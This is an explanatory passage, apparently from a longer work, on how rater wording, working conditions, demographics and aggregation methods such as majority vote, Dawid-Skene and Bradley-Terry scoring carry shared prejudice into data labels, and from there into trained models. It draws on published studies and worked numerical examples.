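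Yang, Qinami and colleagues, a team that included two of ImageNet's creators, later reviewed its categories of people in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020). They judged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories to be offensive or potentially so. They asked workers how readily each of the remaining 1,239 brought an image to mind, and found only 158 that were easy to picture, less than 6 percent of the original number. This is a sensible way to remove "philanthropist", but it is less reliable for a job about which people hold a vivid stereotype, because the stereotype makes the word easy to picture.

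The permitted answers can be a problem even when the question seems neutral. For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Posada collected 210 instruction documents that clients had given to workers in Latin America. One task asked workers to sort faces into White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian and Ambiguous, and allowed "Ambiguous" only if they could not identify the person's race. These American categories made no sense to many of the workers. Another task offered "male", "female" and "other", but defined "other" as a picture with no face. Workers had to label every face male or female, and the finished labels would not show how many they had been unsure about.

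Small changes in a question's wording can also change the labels. In the 2019 experiment on tweets, Sap and colleagues asked raters whether a tweet was offensive to them and whether it could offend anyone. Raters said yes to the second question much more often. A developer could use the answers to either question as "offensive" labels, but the two sets of labels would describe different things.

The layout of the form can also affect the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned raters to five versions of a form that asked whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. Some raters answered both questions on one screen, and others on separate screens, in either order. The share of tweets that raters called hateful or offensive differed considerably between the versions, as did the predictions of models trained on the answers.

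Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) report in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* that the order in which raters saw tweets also affected their judgements. A rater who has just read ten vicious comments may find a rude one mild, or may be tired. Giving each rater a different random order spreads such effects about equally across all items, whereas giving everyone the same order concentrates them on particular items. The labels then become biased if, for example, the photographs of one ethnic group always come last.

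### Who gets the work, and on what terms

Developers choose raters largely by cost and convenience. Most Mechanical Turk workers live in the United States or India, according to surveys cited by Haliburton and colleagues, and in one survey more than 70 percent identified as white. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on labelling from seven research conferences between 2020 and 2025. It classifies 72.8 percent as focused on the Global North (richer and mostly Western countries) and 10.1 percent on the Global South.

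These percentages show where researchers have studied raters, not where raters live, and a good deal of commercial labelling takes place in poorer countries. Each employer there selects workers differently. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 annotators in India, all of whom had the technology or engineering degree that the companies required. The Argentine company that Miceli and Posada studied deliberately hires young people from slums in and around Buenos Aires. Neither workforce should be treated as typical of its country.

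Munir and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that the threat of not being paid forces workers in the Global South to suppress their own cultural views and guess what the client wants. If that is right, labels may reflect the client's prejudices more than the rater's. Their review bases this claim on three studies. Two of them share an author with the review, and those two differ in how well they support the claim.

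Miceli and Posada provide the better support. They spoke to 43 data workers in Argentina and Venezuela, and to managers and clients. The instructions they collected include a warning that workers who give low-quality answers "will be banned and not paid". In practice, an answer counted as accurate if it matched the client's view. Managers at the Argentine company encouraged workers to think about what the client might want. Most workers there said that when the instructions left them unsure, they would go along with the client, who knew what the system was for.

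A Venezuelan worker whom the researchers call Gonzalo described labelling social media posts for hate speech. He said his client would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently, and that the client marked answers wrong if they departed from its standard. A worker in his position can lose pay by following his own judgement. In another task, the client instructed workers not to count antisemitic images as racist.

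Wang and colleagues' interviews in India show a similar chain of command. They are good evidence that annotators have little say, but not that annotators hide their cultural views, because most were outlining objects in road scenes for driverless cars. Their employers set daily targets and often raised them once most people could meet them. One client rejected a batch because the annotators had not separated dry grass from gravel, which the original guidelines had not required. An annotator pointed out that the distinction made no difference where a fence kept the car away from the verge, and his superiors attributed his objection to laziness.

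Neither study measured how much the pressure changed the labels. Miceli and Posada recruited many of their Venezuelan participants through workers' online groups and personal contacts, so people with complaints may have been more likely to take part. It is reasonable to believe that some workers answer as they think the client would, but estimating the size of the effect would require an experiment, such as giving the same comments to two randomly chosen groups of workers and threatening only one group with a ban.

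### How much a rater's background explains

If raters' prejudices depend on who they are, one response is to recruit by quota, for example to match the pool to the population in sex, age and ethnicity. Whether this would help depends on how much of the disagreement between raters is associated with these characteristics.

Groups of raters differ on average in the labels they give. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) compared how different groups labelled the same comments from English Wikipedia. Native English speakers labelled 16.93 percent of them toxic, and non-native speakers 11.80 percent. Women flagged more comments than men (16.37 against 12.06 percent), and people over 30 flagged more than younger people (15.08 against 12.51 percent). The same differences appeared when raters judged whether comments were aggressive or contained personal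 attacks. Some of these differences may not come from prejudice, since non-native speakers may miss some insults.

A consistent difference between groups can still explain very little about individual answers. Suppose that half the answers came from native speakers and half from non-native speakers. The average toxic rate, p, would be 14.4 percent, and each group would lie about 2.6 percentage points from it. The share of all the variation in yes-or-no answers that goes with being a native speaker would be:

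0.0257² / (p × (1 − p)) = 0.0257² / (0.144 × 0.856) ≈ 0.005

Whether a rater is a native speaker accounts for half of one percent of the variation in toxicity ratings, and this is the largest of the four gaps that Liu and colleagues report for toxicity. Much of the variation exists because some comments are more toxic than others, rather than because raters disagree. But even if disagreement made up only a fifth of the variation, being a native speaker would account for less than 3 percent of the disagreement.

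Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested the idea more directly in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. The ecological fallacy is assuming that an individual behaves like the average member of their group. The researchers trained models to predict whether each rater would judge a comment toxic, then added components for characteristics such as age and gender. These did not significantly improve the predictions.

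In 2025 Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues tried again in *Beyond Demographics*, using large language models and five labelling tasks. This time, training with demographic information did make the models better at predicting raters' answers. But most of the improvement came from learning the habits of particular raters, not from patterns shared by people with the same characteristics.

These results are more compatible with the differences between groups than they first seem, because most comments are harmless and raters of every background agree about them. If two groups differ on only one comment in 20, and one group calls those comments "toxic" 60 percentage points more often, the groups will differ by only 3 points over the whole collection. Knowing a rater's group will then hardly help a model predict a typical answer. But the difference is large for the people whom those few comments insult,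 or whose ordinary speech gets flagged. The evidence against using demographics to predict answers is therefore strongest for a mixed collection of comments, and weaker for the slogans and dialects on which groups are most likely to disagree.

Quotas would therefore change most labels only slightly. Based on the Wikipedia figures, replacing a fifth of a pool of native speakers with non-native speakers would lower the expected share of toxic labels by about one percentage point. Quotas also cannot remove a stereotype that most groups share. Haliburton and colleagues had an almost perfectly balanced pool, but the ethnicity of the person in the portrait still had a large effect on the income guesses. They warn that diverse recruiting would produce labels that still reflect society's biases.

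A quota also uses demographics as a proxy for what raters know and believe. A developer who needs raters to understand African American English could test for that directly, since not every Black rater speaks it and some other raters do. Attitudes to race also vary within every group, so a pool with the right mix of ages and ethnicities may still have an unusual mix of opinions. Quotas make most sense when a task depends on experiences that are common in one group and rare elsewhere, and when the client accepts the resulting answers. Hiring more Latin Americans would not have changed the label on Gonzalo's example, because the client had already decided what counted as hateful.

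## Why combining many ratings does not remove a shared prejudice

Developers usually collect several ratings of each item because a single rating depends on who gave it and their mood at the time. Combining the ratings produces a steadier number, but it does not remove a prejudice that the raters share.

### What averaging removes

Suppose that rater j scores a photograph of person i. A simple formula splits the score into four parts:

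yᵢⱼ = tᵢ + g·aᵢ + pⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here tᵢ is the score raters would give person i on average if group membership did not matter. The number aᵢ is 1 if person i belongs to a certain group and 0 if not, and g is the shared group offset, the amount by which raters on average raise or lower that group's scores. The personal offset, pⱼ, is how lenient or harsh rater j is with everyone. The noise, eᵢⱼ, is everything else, including personal taste, mistakes, and any difference between rater j's prejudice and the average.

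The average of n raters' scores for the person is:

ȳᵢ = tᵢ + g·aᵢ + (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n + (eᵢ₁ + … + eᵢₙ)/n

The personal offsets and the noise average zero across all possible raters, because any nonzero average would be part of tᵢ or g. In a random sample of raters, the positive and negative values therefore partly cancel. If the sum of the personal offset and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, its average over n raters has a standard deviation of σ/√n, called the standard error. The group offset g is the same in every score, so averaging does not change it.

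Take a person whom raters would score 3.4 if group did not matter, a group offset of −0.4, and a σ of 1 point.

| Raters | Expected average | Standard error | Range of 95% of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.45 | 2.12 to 3.88 |
| 60 | 3.0 | 0.13 | 2.75 to 3.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 0.03 | 2.94 to 3.06 |

With five raters, the average may match the true score of 3.4 by luck. With 1,000 raters it almost never will, even though the label looks very precise. The expected squared error is g² + σ²/n, where g is the offset shared by the group, σ² is the variance among individual raters, and n is the number of raters. This error falls from 0.36 with five raters to 0.18 with 60 and 0.16 with 1,000. With seven or more raters, the shared offset contributes more to the error than individual variation does, and hiring more people from the same pool cannot reduce that offset.

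A researcher also cannot determine the size of g from the ratings alone, because their average gives only the sum of tᵢ and the offset. Separating the two requires outside information, as in the experiment that told some raters a tweet's likely dialect, or an assumption, such as that both groups should have the same average.

*Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) models a rater's judgement of an item as a weighted sum of the item's features. One of these might be a feature the developer does not want to count, such as the race of the person in a commenter's profile picture. If raters' weights for that feature average zero, it only makes the labels noisier, but if most raters lean the same way, it biases the labels of every item that has the feature.

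### What Condorcet's theorem requires

The best-known argument for trusting large groups comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published it in 1785. It concerns questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter is right with the same probability p, if p is greater than one half, and if the voters' errors are independent, then a larger (odd) number of voters is more likely to reach the correct answer by majority vote. As the number grows, the probability approaches 1. For n voters it is:

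P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up over every k greater than n/2

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time (p = 0.6), a majority vote among five is right 68 percent of the time, and a majority vote among 101 is right about 98 percent of the time.

Raters who work separately can still make correlated errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that even secret votes by people who have never met can be correlated if something influenced them all, such as shared evidence (a misleading witness, for example) or shared concepts. Raters of the same photograph see the same lighting and half-smile, and many grew up with the same stereotypes.

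One can try to preserve independence by treating each set of circumstances that influences the voters as a separate case. But then, according to the encyclopedia entry, the other condition usually fails, because in some circumstances most people are wrong. Suppose that raters judge whether comments are harmful. Nine-tenths of the comments are straightforward, and each rater is right about them 80 percent of the time. The rest are harmless comments in a dialect that most raters misread, and each rater is right about them only 40 percent of the time. Raters' errors are independent within each kind of comment.

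| Comments | One rater | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 80% right | 94% | nearly 100% |
| Misread dialect | 40% right | 32% | 2% |
| All | 76% right | 88% | 90% |

Each additional pair of raters makes the labels worse for people who write in the dialect, but a developer who checks only the bottom row will conclude that more raters make better labels.

The theorem also requires a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. For attractiveness or offensiveness, the nearest substitute is what most people think. Narimanzadeh and colleagues similarly treat the population's average perception as the ground truth. They compare this to the US Supreme Court's 1957 test for obscenity, which relied on the "average person" applying community standards. By this definition, a large random sample of raters will almost certainly give the right answer, even if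 that answer is prejudiced.

### How majority vote hardens a lean

The arithmetic of Condorcet's jury theorem also applies to opinions. If 60 percent of a population would call a certain comment offensive, that answer wins 68 percent of five-person votes and about 98 percent of 101-person votes. A larger panel makes the majority label more reliably "offensive", but the label leaves out the 60 to 40 split that an average would show.

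Majority voting also widens differences between groups. Suppose a typical rater calls 60 percent of one group's comments offensive and 40 percent of another's, and every comment within a group is equally likely to be called offensive. The gap between the groups is 20 percentage points with a single rater, 37 points with a majority of five and 96 points with a majority of 101. Real comments vary, and adding raters rarely changes the label of a clear case, so the gap would widen less in a real collection.

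In *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) proved an upper limit on this effect. The limit depends on the individual raters' gaps and on how variable their answers are. For the five raters in the example, it is 43 points, not far above the actual 37. If all raters lean the same way by a similar amount, the limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of raters. Singer and colleagues conclude that majority vote in small crowds accumulates bias rather than filtering it out.

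Adding raters can help if nearly all of them are more often right than wrong about both groups. The gap between the groups in the majority labels then approaches the gap in the true labels as the number of raters grows. In one simulation, raters were between 50 and 100 percent accurate for one group and between 60 and 100 percent accurate for the other. Majority vote enlarged the gap with fewer than 15 raters, but the excess disappeared with more. Adding raters can therefore help with tasks that are merely harder to judge for one group, but this result does not apply when a prejudice makes most raters wrong about a group, or when no true label exists. The requirement can also be strict. If competent raters are right at least 70 percent of the time and the others may be wrong every time, more than 71 percent of raters must be competent to guarantee the result.

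### Whose answers disappear

A majority vote among three raters can discard a third of the answers, and a vote among a large odd number of raters can discard nearly half. The discarded answers may be the ones that would have exposed a prejudice. If one rater in five understands a dialect, raters who understand it form a majority on 10 percent of three-person panels, 6 percent of five-person panels, and almost no panels of 101.

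To see whose answers majority votes discard, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, compared individual raters with the majority on eight tasks, which covered hate speech, sentiment and six emotions. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

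A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Most raters agreed with the majority to a similar degree about joy. For disgust, 27 of the 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3, and about a third of the 1,481 sentiment raters also agreed poorly with the majority. If anything, these figures overstate the agreement, because each rater's own answer counts towards the majority.

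The sentiment dataset also recorded raters' race, gender and political affiliation. White raters' agreement with the majority had an average kappa of 0.42, compared with 0.37 for Black raters, a statistically significant difference. Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant differences by gender or political affiliation. The racial difference is small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviation about 0.26), so many Black raters agreed with the majority more than the typical white rater did. Low agreement can also come from carelessness, but the labels still represent some people's judgements much better than others'.

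Majority vote can also remove rare answers. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) studied posts that three trained annotators had sorted into 11 kinds of sexism. A post could fit several kinds, but each annotator could choose only one, and most chose the most obvious. Majority vote classed 0.71 percent of the analysed posts as backhanded compliments, compared with 1.35 percent when an expert decided. For threats, the figures were 0.92 and 1.75 percent.

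When Pandya and colleagues instead kept the answer that the fewest annotators had chosen, the combined share of five subtler or more serious kinds of sexism rose from 10.88 to 26.13 percent. The rise is partly due to the method, which favours unusual answers, including mistakes. The expert's total for the five was only 12.02 percent. In a separate set of posts, they judged 69 of 100 disagreements to be defensible differences of opinion and the rest to be noise. Always keeping the minority answer would therefore let in many errors along with the neglected views.

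Disagreement can follow a pattern even when researchers know nothing about the raters. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, analysed HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and the raters disagreed on nearly half. In the test set, raters split between "hate speech" and "offensive" on 42.6 percent of the disputed posts, and none chose "normal".

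The raters had also highlighted the words that led to their decisions, which makes it possible to check whether they had misread the posts. Muhumuza and colleagues measured the overlap between two raters' highlights by dividing the number of words both had marked by the number either had marked. The overlap was more than half in 58.2 percent of the pairs who disagreed about hate speech and offensiveness, and some pairs had marked exactly the same words. These raters seem to have read the post the same way but applied different thresholds.

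Muhumuza and colleagues trained three classifiers. The first learned from majority labels, the second learned from soft labels, which keep the spread of answers, and the third had a separate output for each of 106 raters. All three matched the majority on about 80 percent of the undisputed posts, but on only 55 to 58 percent of the disputed ones. Muhumuza and colleagues treat this as a failure of all three methods, but even a rater picked at random from those who labelled a post with a two-to-one split would match the majority only 67 percent of the time. Testing against majority labels also counts a prediction of the minority's answer as wrong, so it is a poor test of methods designed to preserve disagreement.

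The models' confidence is more informative. When the classifier trained on majority labels was wrong about posts on the border between hate speech and offensiveness, its average confidence was 71 percent, compared with 50 percent for the classifier with separate outputs. The majority labels left out the raters' disagreement, so the model learned to treat divided opinions as settled. The paper's title refers to "minority values", but HateXplain has no information about its raters' backgrounds, so the outvoted raters may not have belonged to any social minority.

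### Weighting raters by reliability

A majority vote counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a way to tell the two apart without knowing the right answers. They were concerned with errors in patients' records, but developers now use their algorithm to combine labels from crowdworkers.

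The algorithm estimates the right answers and the raters' error rates from each other:

1. It takes a first guess at the label of each item, usually the majority vote.
2. It treats these guesses as correct and calculates, for each rater, how often they gave each answer to items of each kind. A table of these rates is called a confusion matrix.
3. It uses the rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
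4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that item j has the label k is proportional to:

(share of items with label k) × π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ

Here π₁ is the estimated probability that rater 1 gives the answer they gave to this item when the correct label is k, and the other raters' terms are defined the same way. Multiplying these probabilities is valid only if the raters' errors are independent once the correct label is known, and a shared prejudice violates that condition.

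In an invented example, ten raters label 100 comments, of which 40 are toxic, 40 are harmless and in standard English, and 20 are harmless and in a dialect. Seven raters mistake the dialect for abuse, while the other three understand it. Each rater also gives the opposite of their usual answer on a tenth of the comments of each kind, and each comment gets exactly one of these slips.

The majority called all 20 dialect comments toxic, so the algorithm initially guesses that 60 comments are toxic and 40 are harmless. Each of the seven raters in the majority called 54 of those 60 comments toxic, or 90 percent. Each of the three dissenters called only 38 of them toxic, or 63 percent, because they called most of the dialect comments harmless. All ten raters called 90 percent of the other 40 comments harmless. The algorithm therefore estimates that the three dissenters, the only raters who understand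 the dialect, are the worst at spotting toxicity.

Next it recalculates the labels. The closest vote on any dialect comment is six to four, where one of the seven slipped and sided with the dissenters. The two products are:

toxic: 0.6 × 0.9⁶ × 0.1 × 0.367³ ≈ 0.0016

harmless: 0.4 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.00000026

The odds are about 6,000 to 1 in favour of "toxic", although the vote was only six to four. The labels do not change, so the estimated error rates hardly change either, and the algorithm stops. If seven raters had understood the dialect and three had not, the algorithm would have correctly identified the three as too quick to flag. It estimates each rater's accuracy only from agreement among the raters, so it can correct a prejudice that a minority of them hold but not one that most of them share.

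Munir and colleagues call the assumption behind such methods the "noisy sensor" fallacy, because the methods treat people who see things differently as faulty instruments. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) proved more generally in *JABER* that if a bias persists across the reviewers who check a label, a method that treats their judgements as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Suppose the method assumes reviewers are right 80 percent of the time. Each approval then multiplies the odds in the label's favour by four, and five approvals multiply them by 1,024. But if the bias would have led all five reviewers to approve the label whether or not it was correct, their approvals provide no evidence that it is.

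The Dawid-Skene algorithm often works well when questions have right answers and raters' mistakes are mostly independent. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2023) tested it on judgements of whether one sentence follows from another. With five labels per item, it was right 89.9 percent of the time, against 84.5 percent for majority vote. Some raters in that dataset had answered many questions with about chance accuracy, and the algorithm can give such raters less weight. With only two labels per item, it did slightly worse than majority vote. A simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) gave raters different error rates for positive and negative items. With three labels per item, the algorithm recovered 88.1 percent of the right answers and majority vote recovered 79.4 percent.

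*Fairness and Bias in Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Lazier, Thirmuruganathan and Anahideh, 2023) tested whether such algorithms also make labels fairer. It used two datasets that came with reference labels. In one, crowdworkers predicted whether each of 1,000 criminal defendants would reoffend, with 20 people judging each defendant. In the other, people labelled online comments as toxic or not. Besides majority vote and Dawid-Skene, the paper tested Learning from Crowds, a related algorithm that estimates how well each rater recognises positive and negative items. The gap in the table is the difference between two groups in the share of positive labels. Singer and colleagues, who reused both datasets, compared Black defendants with others, and comments that mention a discriminated group with comments that do not.

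| Method | Reoffending: accuracy | Reoffending: gap | Toxicity: accuracy | Toxicity: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 65.8% | 16.6 points | 92% | 60.7 points |
| Dawid-Skene | 66.3% | 18.3 points | 93% | 63.6 points |
| Learning from Crowds | 66.4% | 18.4 points | 95% | 64.0 points |

The more sophisticated algorithms were slightly more accurate but had slightly larger gaps. Half a percentage point of accuracy amounts to five defendants, so the differences are too small to show that these algorithms widen the gap, but there is no sign that they reduce it.

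Much of the 60.7-point gap in the toxicity labels was probably already in the reference labels, rather than introduced by the raters or the algorithms. Majority vote scored only 0.016 on a measure of the difference in error rates between the groups, where 0 means equal rates. If its errors were that evenly spread, they cannot explain most of the gap. Errors were less evenly spread with Dawid-Skene, which scored 0.051, and Learning from Crowds, which scored 0.060.

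Lazier and colleagues also tried removing raters with large gaps. Accuracy fell, because many of these raters were accurate, and some items were left without any labels. In the toxicity data, raters who were right 80 to 90 percent of the time had an average gap of 45 points, compared with 24 points for those who were right 30 to 40 percent of the time. Where the reference labels differ greatly between groups, any rater who matches them will also have a large gap, so a gap by itself cannot identify a prejudiced rater.

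### Comparing people in pairs

Instead of asking for scores, developers can show raters two items and ask which is more attractive, friendly or offensive. In the rating formula, the difference between rater j's impressions of persons i and k is:

yᵢⱼ − yₖⱼ = (tᵢ − tₖ) + g·(aᵢ − aₖ) + (eᵢⱼ − eₖⱼ)

The personal offset cancels because a rater who is harsh with everyone is equally harsh with both people. The group offset cancels only if both people belong to the group or neither does. If only one does, the whole −0.4 remains.

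A model needs a label for each person, so developers convert the choices into scores, often with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every person a score s and assumes that the probability of a rater choosing i over k is:

P(i chosen over k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sₖ))

People with equal scores each win half the time. A person whose score is 0.8 higher wins 69 percent of the time, and one whose score is 2 higher wins 88 percent. A computer searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Nobody has to compare every pair, because the formula links people through their comparisons with others.

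First Impressions, a dataset for predicting how people's personalities come across, uses this method. It contains 10,000 clips, each about 15 seconds long, of people talking to a camera on YouTube. Crowdworkers compared two clips at a time and chose which person better fitted each of five personality traits and which they would rather invite to a job interview, or answered "don't know". Each clip appears in about 69 of the roughly 345,000 pairs, and only one person judged each pair. The creators fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the choices and rescaled them to between 0 and 1.

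Jacques Junior, Lapedriza and colleagues were the first to analyse the original choices, in *Person Perception Biases Exposed*. They divided the pairs by the perceived sex and ethnicity of the people in them, then counted how often raters chose each side and how often each side had the higher score. The table gives their results for the interview question. The score percentages add up to less than 100 because some pairs had equal scores.

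| Pair | Chosen by raters | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| African-American / Caucasian, all pairs | 47.0% / 53.0% | 41.4% / 56.8% |
| African-American / Caucasian, both women | 45.6% / 54.4% | 37.7% / 60.5% |
| African-American / Caucasian, both men | 48.8% / 51.2% | 47.0% / 51.3% |
| Asian / Caucasian, all pairs | 50.9% / 49.1% | 49.8% / 48.3% |
| Man / woman, all pairs | 48.2% / 51.8% | 44.7% / 53.6% |

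The gap between African-American and Caucasian people was 6.0 points in the raters' choices but 15.4 points in the scores calculated from them. Jacques Junior and colleagues warn that converting choices into scores may magnify biases. Randomness in the raters' choices can explain the wider gap without any new prejudice. Because each choice is partly random, the person with the lower score sometimes wins. Comparing two scores involves no such randomness, so even a tiny lead counts as a win.

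If the Caucasian person has the higher score in 58 of 100 pairs, and raters choose the higher scorer 69 percent of the time, they will choose the Caucasian person in 58 × 0.69 + 42 × 0.31 = 53 pairs. These figures are close to the results in the table, where the Caucasian person has the higher score in 56.8 percent of all pairs, or 58 percent of the pairs with unequal scores (98.2 percent of the total). Randomness in single choices hides part of a consistent preference that shows up in the scores. An employer who always invited the higher scorer would therefore favour Caucasian people by 58 to 42 rather than 53 to 47.

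Scores do not always widen a gap in raters' judgements. In 428 pairs of an Asian man and an African-American woman, raters judged the man more open to experience 56.5 percent of the time, but he had the higher score in only 48.6 percent of the pairs. A person's score depends on all of their comparisons, and 86 percent of the people in the dataset were Caucasian. The pair's comparisons with everyone else must have outweighed their comparisons with each other.

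Jacques Junior and colleagues also looked for a halo effect. They trained a model on Liang and colleagues' attractiveness ratings and used it to estimate how attractive the Caucasian people in the clips were. When comparing two people of the same sex, raters more often chose the more attractive one, both for the personality traits and for the interview question. This tendency was stronger when the difference in attractiveness was larger and when both people were women. Using estimates of apparent age, the researchers found that raters mostly preferred older men but younger women.

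These are only associations, because the people in the clips also differed in what they said and how well they said it. Nobody knows who would have done best in an interview, and the attractiveness estimates reflect the taste of 60 young volunteers. But the pattern resembles the one in the beauty-filter experiment, where only the picture changed, so a halo effect is a reasonable explanation for at least part of it.

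Narimanzadeh and colleagues nevertheless recommend comparisons over majority vote. They simulated 100 raters labelling 512 items, once by a three-person majority vote and once by comparing random pairs. They converted the comparisons into scores with Elo, a chess rating system based on a formula like Bradley-Terry's. Every item started at zero and took points from the items it beat, and those that finished above zero received the positive label. When raters had different thresholds for calling something toxic, comparisons usually gave more accurate labels. This is expected, because a comparison does not depend on a rater's threshold.

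To test for bias, Narimanzadeh and colleagues gave half of the items a feature that should not have mattered but that led raters to judge them lower. The labels of these items were biased both with majority vote and with comparisons between items, but considerably less with comparisons. The researchers say that comparing items does not remove the bias, and they conclude that majority vote inflates it.

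Elo's advantage over majority vote probably comes partly from measuring the bias only on the items with the feature. In the simulation, the feature lowered an item's perceived value by 0.78 on average, on a scale where true values had a standard deviation of 1. Half of the items in each group should get the positive label. Without noise, majority vote would give it to 22 percent of the items with the feature and 50 percent of the others. Elo scores always average zero, so lowering the scores of half the items raises the rest, and Elo would give the label to 35 percent of the items with the feature and 65 percent of the others. The items with the feature do better under Elo, but the gap between the groups is slightly larger, at 30 percentage points instead of 28.

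## What a model learns from prejudiced labels

If raters give one group lower scores on average, a model that predicts their ratings accurately will do the same. Training fits the model to the labels, including the prejudice in them, so nobody has to program that prejudice in.

### Why training preserves the offset

Training adjusts a model to make its squared errors as small as possible. Suppose that three photographs look the same to the model, so that it has to give them all the same score, c, and that their labels are 2.6, 3.0 and 3.4. The average squared error is:

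(1/3) × ((2.6 − c)² + (3.0 − c)² + (3.4 − c)²) = 0.107 + (c − 3.0)²

The 0.107 comes from the spread of the labels and does not depend on c. The rest is zero only if c is 3.0, the average label. The same holds for any set of labels, so a model does best by giving each kind of input the average of its labels.

In the rating formula from the previous section, a person's label consists of t, the score raters would give if group membership did not matter, plus the shared offset g if the person belongs to the group. The noise mostly averages out. The best prediction for a photograph x is therefore:

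f(x) = (average t for photographs like x) + g × P(member | x)

P(member | x) is the probability that a person with such a photograph belongs to the group. If the photograph makes this obvious, the probability is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, so the model applies the full offset to members' scores. With an offset of −0.4, a perfectly trained model gives a 3.0 to a woman in the group whom raters would otherwise have scored at 3.4. The StatsChat blog post *You’ve got to be carefully taught* (2016) explains that such an algorithm looks for the best way to get the "correct" answers and that "there's nothing in the maths about skin colour".

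*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) assumes that an unknown, unbiased label exists and that someone who was trying to be accurate distorted it. Squared error measures how far a prediction is from the distorted label, because the dataset contains no other.

A model that ignores group membership gets a worse score. Suppose that half of the people belong to the group, and that membership is unrelated to anything else in the photographs that affects the ratings. The best such model lowers everyone's score by 0.2, which is too much for half of the people and too little for the others. If p is the group's share of the photographs, the extra squared error is:

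g² × p × (1 − p) = 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04

A model that gave everyone the score t would do even worse, because it would miss the members' labels by the full 0.4. This adds 0.08 to the average squared error.

These penalties are large enough that a developer who picks the model with the lowest error would pick one that copies the prejudice. The best model that Liang and colleagues tested had a typical error of 0.33 points on the five-point scale. If their labels had contained this offset and the model had reproduced it, a version that ignored group would have had a typical error of 0.39, and a version that undid the offset would have had one of 0.44.

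A model that must answer yes or no can be more biased than its raters. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) gives the example of a program that learns to score résumés from a biased hiring manager's past scores. If the manager wrongly rejects more than half of the qualified applicants from a minority group, the classifier that best fits his decisions rejects all of them, which is an example of bias amplification.

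### Deleting the group variable

A developer can delete the ethnicity column from a table of applicants before training. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) explains that this approach, known as "fairness through unawareness", does not work because other columns usually contain the same information. For example, a first name or a browsing history can reveal a person's gender. Features that correlate with group membership are called proxies.

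A photograph has no such column to delete, because the face shows skin colour, age and usually sex. Text can reveal group membership through dialect. The classifier that flagged harmless tweets in African American English received only their wording as input.

A model can learn much of the offset even from an imperfect proxy for group membership. Suppose that a feature correctly identifies the group of 90 percent of people, and that the two groups are equally large. The best model then lowers the scores of people identified as members by 0.36 points and everyone else's by 0.04. Members lose 0.33 points on average and non-members lose 0.07, so a gap of 0.26 remains of the original 0.40. The 10 percent of non-members who are misidentified as members also lose 0.36 points, although the prejudice in the labels was not against their group.

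Ceccon and colleagues measure how strong the proxies in a dataset are by training a second classifier to predict each person's group from the remaining features. If it predicts well, as it nearly always will with photographs of faces, deleting the group column has achieved little.

### Why the test set misses it

The same raters label the training and test data, so both contain the offset. The table continues the example with two equal groups. A positive error means the model's score is higher than the label.

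| Model | Average error, members | Average error, others | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the offset | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores group | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| Undoes the offset | +0.4 | 0 | 0.08 |

Checking the errors separately for each group gives the wrong answer here, although it is usually good practice. The model that reproduces the prejudice seems perfectly fair, while the model that undoes it seems to favour the group by 0.4 points.

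Checking the results for each group separately does find other faults. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler gave an example in The Guardian's *A beauty contest was judged by AI* (2016). Native Americans make up about 2 percent of the US population, so a program could be wrong about all of them and still be 98 percent accurate. Separate results would reveal this if the labels were right.

Checks on raters can also miss prejudice. Liang and colleagues showed their volunteers about a tenth of the faces twice and asked for a third rating if the first two differed too much. This catches careless raters but misses prejudiced raters who mark down the same people both times.

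### Fairness measures that rely on the labels

*Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that many popular measures of fairness treat the test labels as true. Papers about these measures often acknowledge that the labels could be biased, but they rarely measure that bias.

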